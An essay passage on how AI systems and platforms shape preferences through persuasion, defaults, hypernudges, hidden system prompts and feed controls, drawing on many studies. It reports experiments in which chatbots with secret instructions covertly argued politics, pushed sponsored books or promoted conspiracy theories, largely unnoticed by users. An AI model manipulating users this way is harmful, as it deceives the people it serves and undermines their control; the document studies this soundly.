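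Chatbots can select what people see, and they can also argue with them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot and four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

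The covert arguments moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point, and the margin of error includes zero. The one open conversation moved it by 21 points, measured straight afterwards. Much of the difference is because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the argument. But those who did encounter it moved much less than people who had the open conversation, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded. They also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more generally that the large effects found in studies haven't appeared outside them.

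This is less reassuring about the tenant's system than about a chatbot that tries to slip politics into requests for recipes, because the system already deals with food and heating every day and so doesn't have to introduce an unrelated subject. When Velez and colleagues paid the same participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably, their views moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

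Shopping is even closer to the tenant's situation. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people who regularly read e-books to pick one from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people picked one. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did, and fewer than a quarter of its users said they had noticed any bias. Merely listing sponsored books first in the chat had no significant effect compared with search, so the chatbot's persuasion accounted for most of the increase. A shop that can do this can give customers what they ask for and still sell more sponsored books, because it influences what they ask for.

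### Two tests of ownership

Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in Bob's case would also fit a more welcome one. A system might serve the tenant vegetables she dislikes, and lose points at first, until she comes to love them. So something other than the numbers has to explain why the vegetables seem fine and the conspiracy theories don't.

Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin looked for the answer in *higher-order desires*, which are desires about one's own desires. The tenant may want crisps and wish she didn't. For Frankfurt, a desire is fully hers only if she also wants it to move her to act. *Recommender Systems, Autonomy and User Engagement* (2023) uses this idea to criticise services that recommend whatever holds people's attention, because what engages someone may not be what she wants to want. By this test, stated preferences are often a better guide than revealed ones.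 A tenant who says "healthy" and then eats crisps has told the system which desire she wants it to serve.

But a person could pass this test even if her desires are not her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) discusses the possibility of brainwashing a person into endorsing her own motives, in which case her higher-order desires are no more her own than her other desires. Adding a third level of desire to check the second raises the same question about the third.

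More ordinary cases also suggest that approval is a poor guide. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had almost 4,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. People whose chatbot promoted the conspiracy found it more informative than the others did, and trusted AI more afterwards.

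John Christman looks instead at how the person came to have the desire. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 2020) quotes him as saying that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire only if she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Christman adds that her lack of resistance must not come from something that stops her reflecting. This explains why Bob's case differs from the tenant's. Bob as he was would have resisted becoming a conspiracy theorist, while the tenant might well have been glad to learn to like vegetables.

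Salvi and colleagues happened to run something like this test. Participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar, and about a third kept it. The researchers then told them which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. Among people whom the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, which means roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. So most stood by a choice that the chatbot may have steered. This doesn't quite show that they accepted how they came to make that choice, because someone can resent a sales pitch and still want to read the book.

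The same gap produces cases that Christman's test gets wrong. A pianist may love playing and hate the harsh lessons that gave her that love. She would have resisted if she had paid attention as a child, but it seems wrong to say that the love isn't her own. The test can also be too lenient. A person raised to admire whoever indoctrinated her might learn the whole story and approve. Christman would reply that her upbringing stopped her reflecting properly, but then he needs to say which influences do that, which is hard without already assuming what makes a preference one's own.

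### Every preference has causes

If outside influence were enough to make a preference someone else's, nobody would own any. The tenant's taste for lentils may come from her grandmother, and her idea of a warm room from the climate she grew up in. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* says that autonomy only requires people to be able to assess their desires critically, not to create them from nothing. Incompatibilist philosophers think a person doesn't govern herself if causes beyond her control fully determine her motives. If they are right and this applies to everyone, every heating system fails equally, but the tenant still needs a way to choose between them.

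So the third premise is false as it stands, and the argument needs a narrower one. A plausible version is that a cause undermines her control if she can't assess it. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. This fits the conspiracy experiment, in which participants' new beliefs faded after the researchers corrected what the chatbot had told them.

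Acceptable influence is harder to distinguish from manipulation when nobody lies. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems beat champion debaters largely because they could produce more information more quickly. When they limited an AI to human speed and message length, debaters who had practised with a coaching tool could match it. A person who can inspect one reason may be unable to inspect forty in a few minutes.

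Telling people about an influence does not always remove it. Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled those books as sponsored, but 55.5% of that group still picked a sponsored book. Ashton and Franklin hold that people can be manipulated even when they know about the manipulation and understand how it works.

For public questions, researchers can compare an AI's influence with that of a better process. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as its standard. In these polls, people hear from experts and discuss an issue with one another before giving their opinion. If a chatbot moves people in the same direction as deliberation does, that is some evidence that its influence is good for them. Researchers can't make this comparison for the temperature of the tenant's bedroom, because nobody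 has held a deliberative poll on it.

The formula suggests a different answer, which depends on who gains control as well as whether she loses it. Her grandmother's influence belongs to $x$. It may be far stronger than the vendor's, and she may never have examined it, but her grandmother can't adjust it when the price of gas goes up. The vendor can adjust its own influence, and it also carries out the preference that results. So a weak influence from the vendor may matter more for control than a strong one from her family. An undetected boiler fault could also leave her with an adapted taste for 18 degrees. She might then have reason to doubt that the taste is her own, but nobody would have gained control over her.

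It can still be good for a system to change what people want. Ashton and Franklin give the example that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, and would benefit from a recommender that helped him. They suggest that a system should learn people's *meta-preferences*, or preferences about their preferences. Where it can predict that a recommendation will change someone's tastes, it should ask her first, a little as film ratings warn people before they watch. *What do you want to want?* (2022) tested a related idea in simulation, with users who could correct a recommender towards the tastes they hoped to acquire. It worked, but recommendations became less accurate, and both recommendations and tastes became more alike across users.

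Ashton and Franklin admit that a system could avoid this constraint by changing the meta-preferences too. They expect this to be harder, because such preferences are more stable, but nobody knows how much harder. Even so, a tenant who asked for help with liking vegetables has much less reason to complain than one whose tastes the system changed because the grocer had a surplus.

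## How much do defaults decide?

Whoever shaped the tenant's preferences, she has stated only a few of them. Suppose her system has 20 settings with two positions each: heating on or off while she is out, own-brand or branded groceries, news with or without crime stories, and so on. Suppose also that "comfortable, cheap, healthy" fixes four of them. The number of arrangements that fit what she said is then

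$$2^{20-4} = 2^{16} = 65{,}536$$

and the system, or the company that made it, picks one.

This count overstates how much the company decides. She may not care about ten of the remaining 16 settings, and Pettit would treat arrangements that differ only in those ten as the same option. That would leave six settings that she cares about but never mentioned, which still allow 64 arrangements. The count also gives every setting equal weight, although she may have mentioned the ones she cares about most. But the system has to do something about the settings she left out, and what it does when a person specifies nothing is the *default*.

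### Why people keep defaults

People often keep a default even when they can see it and change it easily. Some countries ask people to tick a box if they want to be organ donors, and others ask them to tick it if they don't. Sign-up rates are in the high 90% range where people have to opt out, and far lower where they have to opt in. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes three mechanisms that could explain such differences, separately or together.

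One reason people keep defaults is *effort*. Keeping a default takes none, while changing it takes at least a click and sometimes much more. Chile used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement. People may also take a default as an *implied recommendation*, and defaults work less well on people who distrust whoever set them. Finally, the default can become a *reference point*. People then judge the alternatives as gains or losses relative to it, and losses matter more to them. A tenant may therefore be reluctant to turn the heating down from 21 degrees to 19 because of the lost warmth, but also reluctant to turn it up from 19 to 21 because of the extra cost.

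These mechanisms aren't equally bad for control. If the tenant keeps a setting because she thinks the vendor knows more about boilers, she is taking advice, which may be good. If she keeps it because changing it is tedious, she has a preference that never reaches the system. A default that acts as a reference point is the most awkward case, because it can change what she prefers, and then she has no hidden preference to discover.

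In 2001 the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that had begun to enrol new employees in its pension plan unless they declined. Many more employees took part than before, but a substantial share also kept the default contribution rate and investment fund, a combination that few had chosen when they had to sign up themselves. These employees plausibly wanted a pension, but it is much less likely that so many of them wanted that particular rate and fund. The tenant who asked for healthy food is in a similar position if the system also picks the shop, the brand and the delivery day.

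### How strong is the effect?

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons between opt-out and opt-in designs, with 73,675 participants in total, and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. When people chose between two options, making one the default raised its share by about 27 percentage points. But the results varied widely. The default had a significant effect in the expected direction in 46 comparisons, had no significant effect in ten, and made people less likely to choose the default option in two. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and smaller ones on environmental choices, perhaps because people care less about which product they buy. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that the effort of switching mattered, but this is weak evidence because the experiments hardly varied that effort.

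Averages like this may be too high if journals prefer to publish striking results. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found hints of the opposite, because the missing studies seemed to have larger effects. Filling them in raised the estimate to 0.80. They advise caution, since one of their checks is unreliable when results vary this much.

The evidence for nudges in general is weaker. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges and found a moderate average effect. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data and found no evidence of an average effect after correcting for publication bias. That average combines defaults with labels, reminders and other nudges, so the result doesn't show that defaults have no effect. But it is a good reason to look for large trials by researchers who also publish null results.

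*How does the design of social media content controls shape users' choice?* (Shakhina, Skotida and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 3,500 British adults. Participants signed up to a mock social media platform and chose between "All content types" and "Reduced sensitive content", which removed most of the posts containing hate, violence or misinformation. For some, neither option was pre-selected, while for others "All content types" was. *Are content controls the answer to helping people curate their online feeds*, by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, reports a small follow-up experiment that pre-selected the reduced feed instead. *Boosting Children's Safety Online*, by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, reports a similar trial with children.

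| Who chose | Safer feed pre-selected | Nothing pre-selected | Other feed pre-selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 42% took the safer feed | 24% | 15% |
| Children aged 13 to 17 | 69% | 51% | – |

We can use the adult figures to estimate how often the default decided the outcome for this one setting. About 15% of people took the safer feed even when the platform had selected the full one, and 58% took the full feed even when the platform had selected the safer one. If the groups were alike and nobody rejected an option just because it was the default, the platform decided for the remaining 27%, or roughly one person in four, which happens to match the average in the meta-analysis.

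If the tenant's 16 open settings worked the same way and she saw all of them, the defaults would decide about four ($16 \times 0.27 \approx 4.3$). But she sees none of them, so the defaults decide all 16. Experiments on defaults nearly always show people the choice, so they probably understate how much defaults decide in a home where people aren't shown it.

### Does keeping a setting mean approving of it?

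After participants had browsed the feed, Shakhina and colleagues offered them a one-click chance to change their choice. People who had started with a default switched no more often than people who had chosen without one, 87% of whom kept their first choice. The researchers had expected more switching in the default group, which would have suggested that the default had distorted people's choices.

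The trial doesn't show why participants stayed with the default feed. Some may have had no strong preference between the two feeds, as Shakhina and colleagues suspect. Others may have stayed because people tend to keep whatever they have, including a setting they never really chose. Participants who disliked the default's results could easily have left, but that doesn't establish that the default did no harm. It is equally hard to tell why the tenant says nothing about her groceries.

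Even people who override a default may do so too late. Ofcom's *Protective defaults for social media platforms* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which a mock video site automatically either played or skipped videos it had flagged as harmful. Similar numbers of people ended up skipping the videos under both defaults, but when the videos played automatically, many more people had watched part of one first. A tenant who cancels an unwanted grocery order after the van has left has the same problem.

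### Do people look at their settings?

The Behavioural Insights Team's *Active Online Choices* (2020) reports that most participants in a British public consultation who had tried to change their online settings found it difficult and questioned whether the settings gave them meaningful control. Ofcom reports that only 26% of people have ever used content controls. Some of the others may be happy with what they see, so low use doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

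Ofcom's *On-platform interventions for content controls* (2024) tested whether reminders lead people to check their content settings. In the trial, 3,602 adults scrolled through a mock feed in which half the posts were hateful, violent or misleading. Without a reminder, 4.3% checked their settings. This rose to 16.7% with a pop-up that said the feed was their choice, and to 22.5% with one that said checking took just two steps. The second pop-up worked best when it appeared after people had seen some of the content.

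Even so, 44% of participants finished with a setting that didn't match what they said they usually preferred. Afterwards, 49% said they were usually comfortable with reduced sensitive content, but only 8.3% had finished with that setting. The mock platform may explain part of the gap, since 41% of those who never checked their setting said they were curious to see what was on the platform. Another 30% hadn't known they could check.

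The reminders improved people's feeling of control more than they improved their settings. About 65% of those who saw one said it made them feel in control of their feed, although fewer than a quarter had checked their settings and fewer than half ended up with the setting they said they usually preferred. *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online* (Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which Twitter users were more satisfied with their feeds when they could see control settings, whether or not the settings worked. A vendor could therefore make the tenant feel more in control by adding controls that have no effect.

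Getting people to open their settings isn't enough either. In Ofcom's 2026 trial, 8,918 adults and teenagers received a pop-up that they couldn't dismiss for a few seconds. About three-quarters opened their settings, and 92% of those kept every default. The defaults were all protective, such as blocking messages from strangers. Most participants supported such defaults, so many may have kept them because they agreed with them. But no group started with the opposite defaults, so we can't tell from the 92% how much the defaults influenced people. Around a third of the adults also misunderstood what the settings did.

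Hsu and colleagues found much more interest in changing settings when people used their own accounts. They first showed 75 people a list of 35 Facebook settings, 11 of them invented, and asked which were real. The average respondent got 23 right, one fewer than if they had called all 35 real, and about half did no better than chance. People who spent more time on Facebook were more confident but not more accurate.

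The researchers then asked 36 other people to find six settings on their own accounts, and everyone whose session they could analyse struggled with at least one. Ten people looking for a way to delete their account permanently chose the option that only suspends it, and eight of them thought it would delete the account. Facebook redesigned its notification settings during the study, and turning off the sound for messages took an average of 34 seconds on the old page and 73 on the new one.

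Hsu and colleagues led 35 participants through their Facebook settings and asked about each one. 94% changed something, and more than half deleted a topic that Facebook had wrongly guessed they were interested in. Some may have changed a setting partly because a researcher was sitting next to them. Still, they had left the old settings in place for years, and it would have been a mistake to take that as agreement.

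### Defaults that keep changing

A person can opt out of a fixed default once and forget about it. In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung used the term *hypernudge* for choice architecture (the way options are selected, ordered and presented) that draws on data about each person and keeps changing. A canteen that puts salad at the front shows every customer the same layout until someone changes it. A hypernudging system adjusts what it shows a person next based on how she and everyone else have responded.

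The usual defence of nudges, that people remain free because they can opt out, is less convincing for hypernudges. The tenant may not be able to tell what she would be opting out of, because there is no fixed arrangement to inspect. Comparing notes with a neighbour won't help much if his system shows him something else. The system can also adjust the opt-out itself, for instance by offering it when she is busy.

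Repetition makes this worse. Suppose the system suggests a grocer that pays it a commission, and on any given evening there is a 5% chance that the tenant agrees because she is too tired to think about it. If it asks once, she will almost certainly keep her old grocer. If it asks every evening for 30 days and stops only when she agrees, the chance that she ends up switching is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$$

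She could have refused in a second each time, but she would have had to refuse again every day until she accepted, and accepting once would have settled the matter.

If a resident turns the heating down every night before bed, a system that learns to do it for her follows her wishes better than a single default for every flat in the building. But such personal defaults threaten her control when the system adapts to her inattention instead of her preferences, and she may find it hard to tell which is happening.

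### Instructions the user never sees

AI assistants come with defaults written in plain language. A *system prompt* contains standing instructions from the company that makes or deploys an assistant, and it takes precedence over what the user types. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, collected 1,309 system prompts from official releases and online collections. The nine from Anthropic averaged 11,714 characters, while "comfortable, cheap, healthy" has 27. The comparison gives some idea of how much the tenant leaves for others to specify, though length is a poor measure of influence.

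The model's developer sets rules that nobody else can override. A company that builds a product on the model adds its own instructions, which rank above any custom instructions from the user. Most providers keep their system prompts confidential and tell the model not to reveal them. This can protect users as well as trade secrets, because a published prompt may be easier to attack.

Only some of the instructions in a system prompt are defaults. An instruction to keep answers short is a default if users can get a longer answer by asking. An instruction never to mention a rival grocer is a limit, because it applies whatever the user says. Users can't tell the two apart until they ask for the opposite, and they are unlikely to ask about a grocer they have never heard of. Some defaults also aren't written down. For example, a model that shops for people can favour certain products because of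 its training.

Companies can also change these instructions overnight. In July 2025, xAI deleted an instruction that told its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, then added a similar one three days later. Someone who asked Grok the same question every day that week might have received different answers even though her preferences hadn't changed. Grok is like the heating system in the earlier comparison that obeys until the policy changes.

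Neumann and colleagues also surveyed 109 people, most of whom used AI at least several times a week. While 78.9% of respondents wanted some influence over system prompts, only 8.3% wanted to edit them without restriction. The most popular choice, at 20.2%, was setting preferences without writing the prompt, followed by choosing from ready-made options. One participant explained, "I do not want to act as a developer for the AI."

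The survey is small, but it suggests that users care about hidden instructions and that giving them the full text wouldn't satisfy everyone. Most participants seem to want a competent company to write the instructions, and to want a say themselves in the parts that affect them. The company would still decide which parts those are.

### Which defaults leave people in control?

The obvious defence of defaults is that people can't do without them. The flat has to have some temperature before the tenant states a preference, and a system that waited for her to choose all 20 settings would be useless on the first cold night. Many people also prefer not to choose, and a good default serves them well.

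This is right about the flat as a whole, but not about every setting. A system can leave a particular choice open and ask, as the sign-up trial did when it pre-selected nothing. Asking has limits, since only five people in that group opened the explanation of what "sensitive content" meant. But better questions help. When Shakhina and colleagues put examples on the screen, the share choosing the safer feed rose from 24% to 29%. The UK government's *Active choices* reports that in its first experiment, people using any of the redesigned choice screens completed tasks more accurately, understood the consequences better and felt more in control than those using the comparison design.

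A platform needs some default, but that doesn't determine which one it should pick. Measures of what most people want, the natural basis for choosing, depend on how the question is asked. In the sign-up trial, 24% took the safer feed when nothing was pre-selected, whereas in the reminder trial, 49% said they were usually comfortable with that kind of feed. A platform could honestly cite the first figure to justify showing everything or the second to justify filtering. Whichever default it picks, a large minority will need to change it.

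So it matters more what happens to people whom the default doesn't suit. Among 16- and 17-year-olds in Ofcom's 2026 trial, 72% supported switching protective settings on by default, but support fell to 64% for settings that under-18s couldn't switch off, so some evidently wanted to be able to refuse the protection.

The tenant can stay in control of a setting she never mentioned if she can find out what the system assumed and correct it with a sentence before the system does anything she can't undo. The change also has to last. Hsu and colleagues mention Facebook users who set their feeds to chronological order without knowing that the site would later switch them back. A default of 19 degrees, shown on the wall and open to correction, easily meets these conditions, but a default grocer that the system chose for its commission and suggests again after every refusal doesn't, even if she likes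 the food.

Showing her all 16 open settings would probably be pointless, because she would skim them. After the first month, the system could instead show her the six that had made the most difference, and how each alternative would have turned out for her. She might well leave all six unchanged, as most people in the trials did, but she would at least know what she was turning down.

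## Do feeds change when users say what they want?

The tenant may want to correct her system's choice of news the way she would correct its choice of grocer, by saying what she prefers. Users of some large platforms can already try this. In February 2026, Meta introduced a feature called Dear Algo on Threads, its text-based social network. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), a user writes a public post that starts with "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something, and her feed then changes for three days. She can also repost another person's request to apply it to her own feed.

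Asking for feed changes in a public post works for someone who wants more basketball during a live game, but someone who wants fewer posts about dieting may not want everyone to wonder why. In June 2026, Meta's *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads* announced a private alternative, Your Algo, which lets users choose whether a request lasts one, three or seven days. Instagram has had a similar feature, Your Algorithm, since December 2025. Meta's *User Control*, a list of the company's settings, describes it as a way for users to name topics they want to see more or less of.

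Requests that expire after a few days suit passing interests, and they stop affecting the feed even if people forget they made them. But someone who never wants to see gambling posts on Threads would have to renew a seven-day request every week. She could add "gambling" to her hidden words instead, but that might also hide a suggested post about quitting gambling.

Some requests have no effect. Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* quotes the head of Threads as saying that the company rejects some of them, such as those for material it doesn't allow. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* notes that Meta hasn't disclosed how much weight a request gets relative to other signals, or how the system handles conflicting requests. So users know how long a request lasts, but not how much it changes their feed.

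### From a request to a ranking

*CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to build such a control in enough detail to show where a request enters the ranking. It doesn't describe Threads, although one of the researchers works at Meta.

An ordinary feed scores each post $i$ for a user $u$ by adding up predictions, such as how likely she is to like it or comment on it, after multiplying each by a weight. CTRL-Rec adds a term for her request $r$:

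$$\text{score}(u,i,r) = \sum_k w_k f_k(u,i) + w_{\text{control}}\,v(u,i,r)$$

The $f$'s are the usual predictions, which mostly reflect her revealed preferences. The new term, $v$, estimates how satisfied she would be with the post given what she asked for.

A language model could work out $v$ by reading every post, but a large platform would then need billions of judgments for each request. Carroll and colleagues had language models do the judging in advance, using films:

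1. One model wrote requests that users of a film-rating site might make, from wishes for a single evening to lasting rules.
2. Another model scored how well randomly chosen films matched those requests, which produced 220,000 examples.
3. The researchers trained smaller models on these examples to turn any request and any film into lists of numbers. Combining two such lists approximates the score that the large model would have given.

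The platform can prepare the films' numbers beforehand, so it only has to process a new request once. Feeds normally pick a shortlist from an enormous stock and then rank it, and this method takes little enough computation to influence the shortlist itself. A request that only reorders the shortlist can't add anything to it. The smart home that couldn't suggest a cheaper tariff had the same problem.

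The training didn't use approval from real people, so $v$ is a language model's estimate of what would satisfy someone who made that request. The estimate may be good, but the user's only direct way to correct it is to rephrase the request.

The weight on her request can matter as much as the wording. Carroll and colleagues got better results by ranking all the films twice, once by predicted engagement and once by fit with the request, and then mixing the two ranks. In their user study the request had a weight of 0.995, which sounds like total obedience. Suppose the mix is a weighted average, and that film A comes 1st for engagement and 300th for the request, while film B comes 50,000th for engagement and 10th for the request. The lower result wins:

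$$A:\; 0.005 \times 1 + 0.995 \times 300 \approx 298.5 \qquad B:\; 0.005 \times 50{,}000 + 0.995 \times 10 \approx 260$$

B wins, as the user would want. With a weight of 0.9, which still sounds generous, A scores about 270 and B about 5,009, so the film she would have got anyway wins. She typed the same words both times. This weight is part of $c$, the will of whoever runs the system, in the earlier formula for decisive preferences. Platforms usually choose such weights by testing different versions on their users, though Carroll and colleagues note that a platform could easily let each user set this one.

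In a test of the method, 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, each spent eight minutes looking for films using filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes using the same filters plus a text box for requests.

| Measure | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences (out of 7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Control over recommendations (out of 7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
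| Recommended films they had already seen | 15% | 5% |
| Recommended films they marked as interesting | 14% | 16% |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. People found it much easier to say what they wanted, but rated their control only one point higher. This gap fits the idea that stating a preference is easier than getting it satisfied, though the two scales may not be comparable. One participant started with a detailed request, then chose to be vague because she didn't want exactly what she had asked for.

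The sample was a small group of film enthusiasts, and the language models' training data probably covered most of the films. New posts that the models hadn't been trained on would be harder to rank. The method also can't yet handle requests about the feed as a whole, such as "half local news and half sport". Still, the results show that a request in words can have a large effect on a ranking when the people running the system want it to.

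### Testing the controls from outside

It is less clear whether platforms want feeds to change when users say what they want. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, documented a Facebook user with health anxiety who kept seeing distressing medical posts. The user had asked more than 100 times to see fewer of them, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, concluded in 2022 that YouTube's controls were also ineffective.

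The best recent audit is more favourable. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran automated TikTok accounts that showed an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. They copied an account's viewing history to several new accounts and had each react in its own way, to see what would have happened if the same user had behaved differently. This is very close to the test of changing a person's preference while holding everything else fixed.

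TikTok adapted to an interest quickly. After 25 videos found by searching and 200 more in the main feed, cooking made up 44.5% of the videos shown to accounts that watched every cooking video, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. In a test with copied accounts, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for those that kept watching it, 16% for those that started skipping it, and 4.75% for those that pressed "Not Interested", which wasn't significantly different from the share for an account with no history. So pressing "Not Interested" reduced cooking videos more than skipping did, even though these accounts had watched each video before rejecting it.

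The result was less consistent across 15 further runs on the three topics. "Not Interested" worked better than skipping in ten of them and no better in five. TikTok also makes the button hard to find, since users have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video.

Kaplan and colleagues then had some accounts stop objecting and start watching the topic again. The topic came back significantly in 11 of 15 runs for accounts that had only skipped, and in 5 of 15 for accounts that had used the button. Whether its return is a failure depends on the person. Someone who has taken up cooking again is glad to see recipes. But someone who rejected betting videos because she was trying to quit, and then watched one late at night, would probably want the system to stick to what she had told it. The button doesn't let her say which case applies to her, so her behaviour can override her statement.

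Real users are less persistent than a program that rejects every video on a topic. Kaplan and colleagues accept that a control can have a measurable effect and still disappoint the people who use it.

Researchers don't seem to have published an audit of Dear Algo, Your Algo or Your Algorithm yet. Results for TikTok's button wouldn't apply to them, and may not hold for TikTok for long. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that audits of TikTok are hard to reproduce and soon go out of date.

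Official audits haven't shown how much feeds change when users change their options. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to hire independent auditors every year. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared the first reports, which cover the year to June 2024. YouTube's auditors looked at recommendations before and after changing the options and reported that the options had an influence, but didn't measure how much. Meta's auditors confirmed that users could find and change an option. TikTok's auditors wrote that they couldn't get enough evidence to determine whether changing the options had properly altered recommendations throughout the period.

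TikTok received the worst audit results, but this may be only because its auditors were the most candid about the limits of their evidence. Solarova and colleagues found that auditors who admitted such limits tended to reach negative conclusions, while the other platforms passed their audits with evidence that was no stronger. For users, a pass may therefore mean only that the switch exists.

### Ranking by what people say they want

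A working control helps only the people who use it, so a platform could instead rank everyone's feed by what they say they want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) examined what this would change on Twitter. They compared the posts Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose for people with the newest posts from accounts those people followed, and asked them about both.

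The algorithm showed more angry posts and more posts hostile to people's political opponents. Readers said such posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm had chosen. This is good evidence that clicks and replies are a poor guide to what people would ask for, at least in politics.

Milli and colleagues then reordered the posts by people's own answers about what they wanted to see. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have given people more posts they already agreed with. Pandey and Milli, who both worked on the study, note that each person had only twenty posts to rank and that the engagement algorithm had picked ten of them. People might have welcomed a civil post from the other side if the twenty had included one. So it is unclear whether the echo chamber came from people's preferences or from the shortlist.

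The same tension seems to persist on X (formerly Twitter). Stanford University (2026) reports a study that scored posts against users' answers to a standard values questionnaire. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach that user's main feed than posts that matched them. The researchers think people seek out what fits their values but react to what provokes them. They have built a browser extension that reorders the feed by stated values, though they warn that it could just echo people's tastes.

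None of this shows that feeds should always put stated preferences first. A person who asks only for agreeable news may become badly informed, and her clicks sometimes reveal an interest she forgot to mention. But she still has control over a feed that does what she asked, even if it creates an echo chamber that is bad for her or for public debate.

The task in these studies was also easier than writing a request. Milli and colleagues asked people about posts they were looking at, while a Threads user has to describe posts she hasn't seen yet. People may well be better at recognising what they want than at describing it.

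### Sliders that do nothing

Users might not notice if a platform ignored their requests. *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which settings made Twitter users more satisfied whether or not they worked. A slider that supposedly adjusted how popular the posts were, but actually shuffled them, raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. When the feed didn't match what people expected, they often blamed themselves. The real settings on people's own accounts did little for their satisfaction, and many scrolled quickly past what they didn't want.

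*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 762 Americans, who browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Each person got one of five versions: a working popularity slider, a fake slider, a button that only swapped the top two conversations, no setting, or a shuffled feed with no setting. Comparing these groups let the researchers separate four reasons why a fake control might please people.

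| Possible reason | Who should then be more satisfied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations: people think the slider will improve the feed, so they feel in control and like the feed more | Those who use a slider, real or fake | A slight increase |
| Clicking: people have learned to associate clicking with getting something good | Those who click anything, even the swap button | No practical effect |
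| Sovereignty: people value being able to take control | Those who have a slider but leave it alone | No increase |
| Randomness: shuffling brings up fresher posts | Those with a shuffled feed and no slider | No practical effect |

The effect was much smaller than in 2018. The largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. Fewer than a third of the people who had a slider used it. Among those who used the fake one, the estimated chance of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%. Hsu and colleagues adjusted for several differences between people who used a slider and people who didn't, but people chose whether to use one, so the evidence for the expectations explanation isn't conclusive.

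Hsu and colleagues suspected that the effect might be stronger for people looking at their own feeds, but it was still small among the 123 Twitter users who did. In this group, people who had a slider and left it alone felt more in control than people without one, but weren't more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues suggest that "I felt in control" meant to some people that they could change the feed if they wanted to, and to others that they had changed it. This resembles Pettit's distinction between virtual and active control, except that a fake slider can create either feeling without providing either kind of control.

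The 2018 result may have been larger because that experiment showed only ten posts at a time. Even a fake slider helped people there by bringing up new posts when they moved it, whereas people in the newer experiment could scroll for more. So a vendor probably can't please the tenant much with a dummy setting, despite what the earlier finding suggested. But both sliders changed the feed immediately, and neither experiment tested how people would react to a request that is supposed to work over several days.

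### Feeling in control of the same feed

*Negotiating the Shared Agency between Humans & AI in the Recommender System* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment, still under way when the paper was published, designed to separate people's sense of control from what the system selects. Participants use one of several versions of a news site. One version only tells them what data the site uses. Others also let them refuse to share data, or choose how much of the news an algorithm should recommend. Everyone then gets the same twelve headlines, so any difference in how much control they feel should come from the process and not from the news.

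An explanation may be little comfort if it only tells you that a company tracks you and you can't do anything about it. Explanations can also be false. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to some accounts by saying they had commented on similar videos, although those accounts had never commented on anything.

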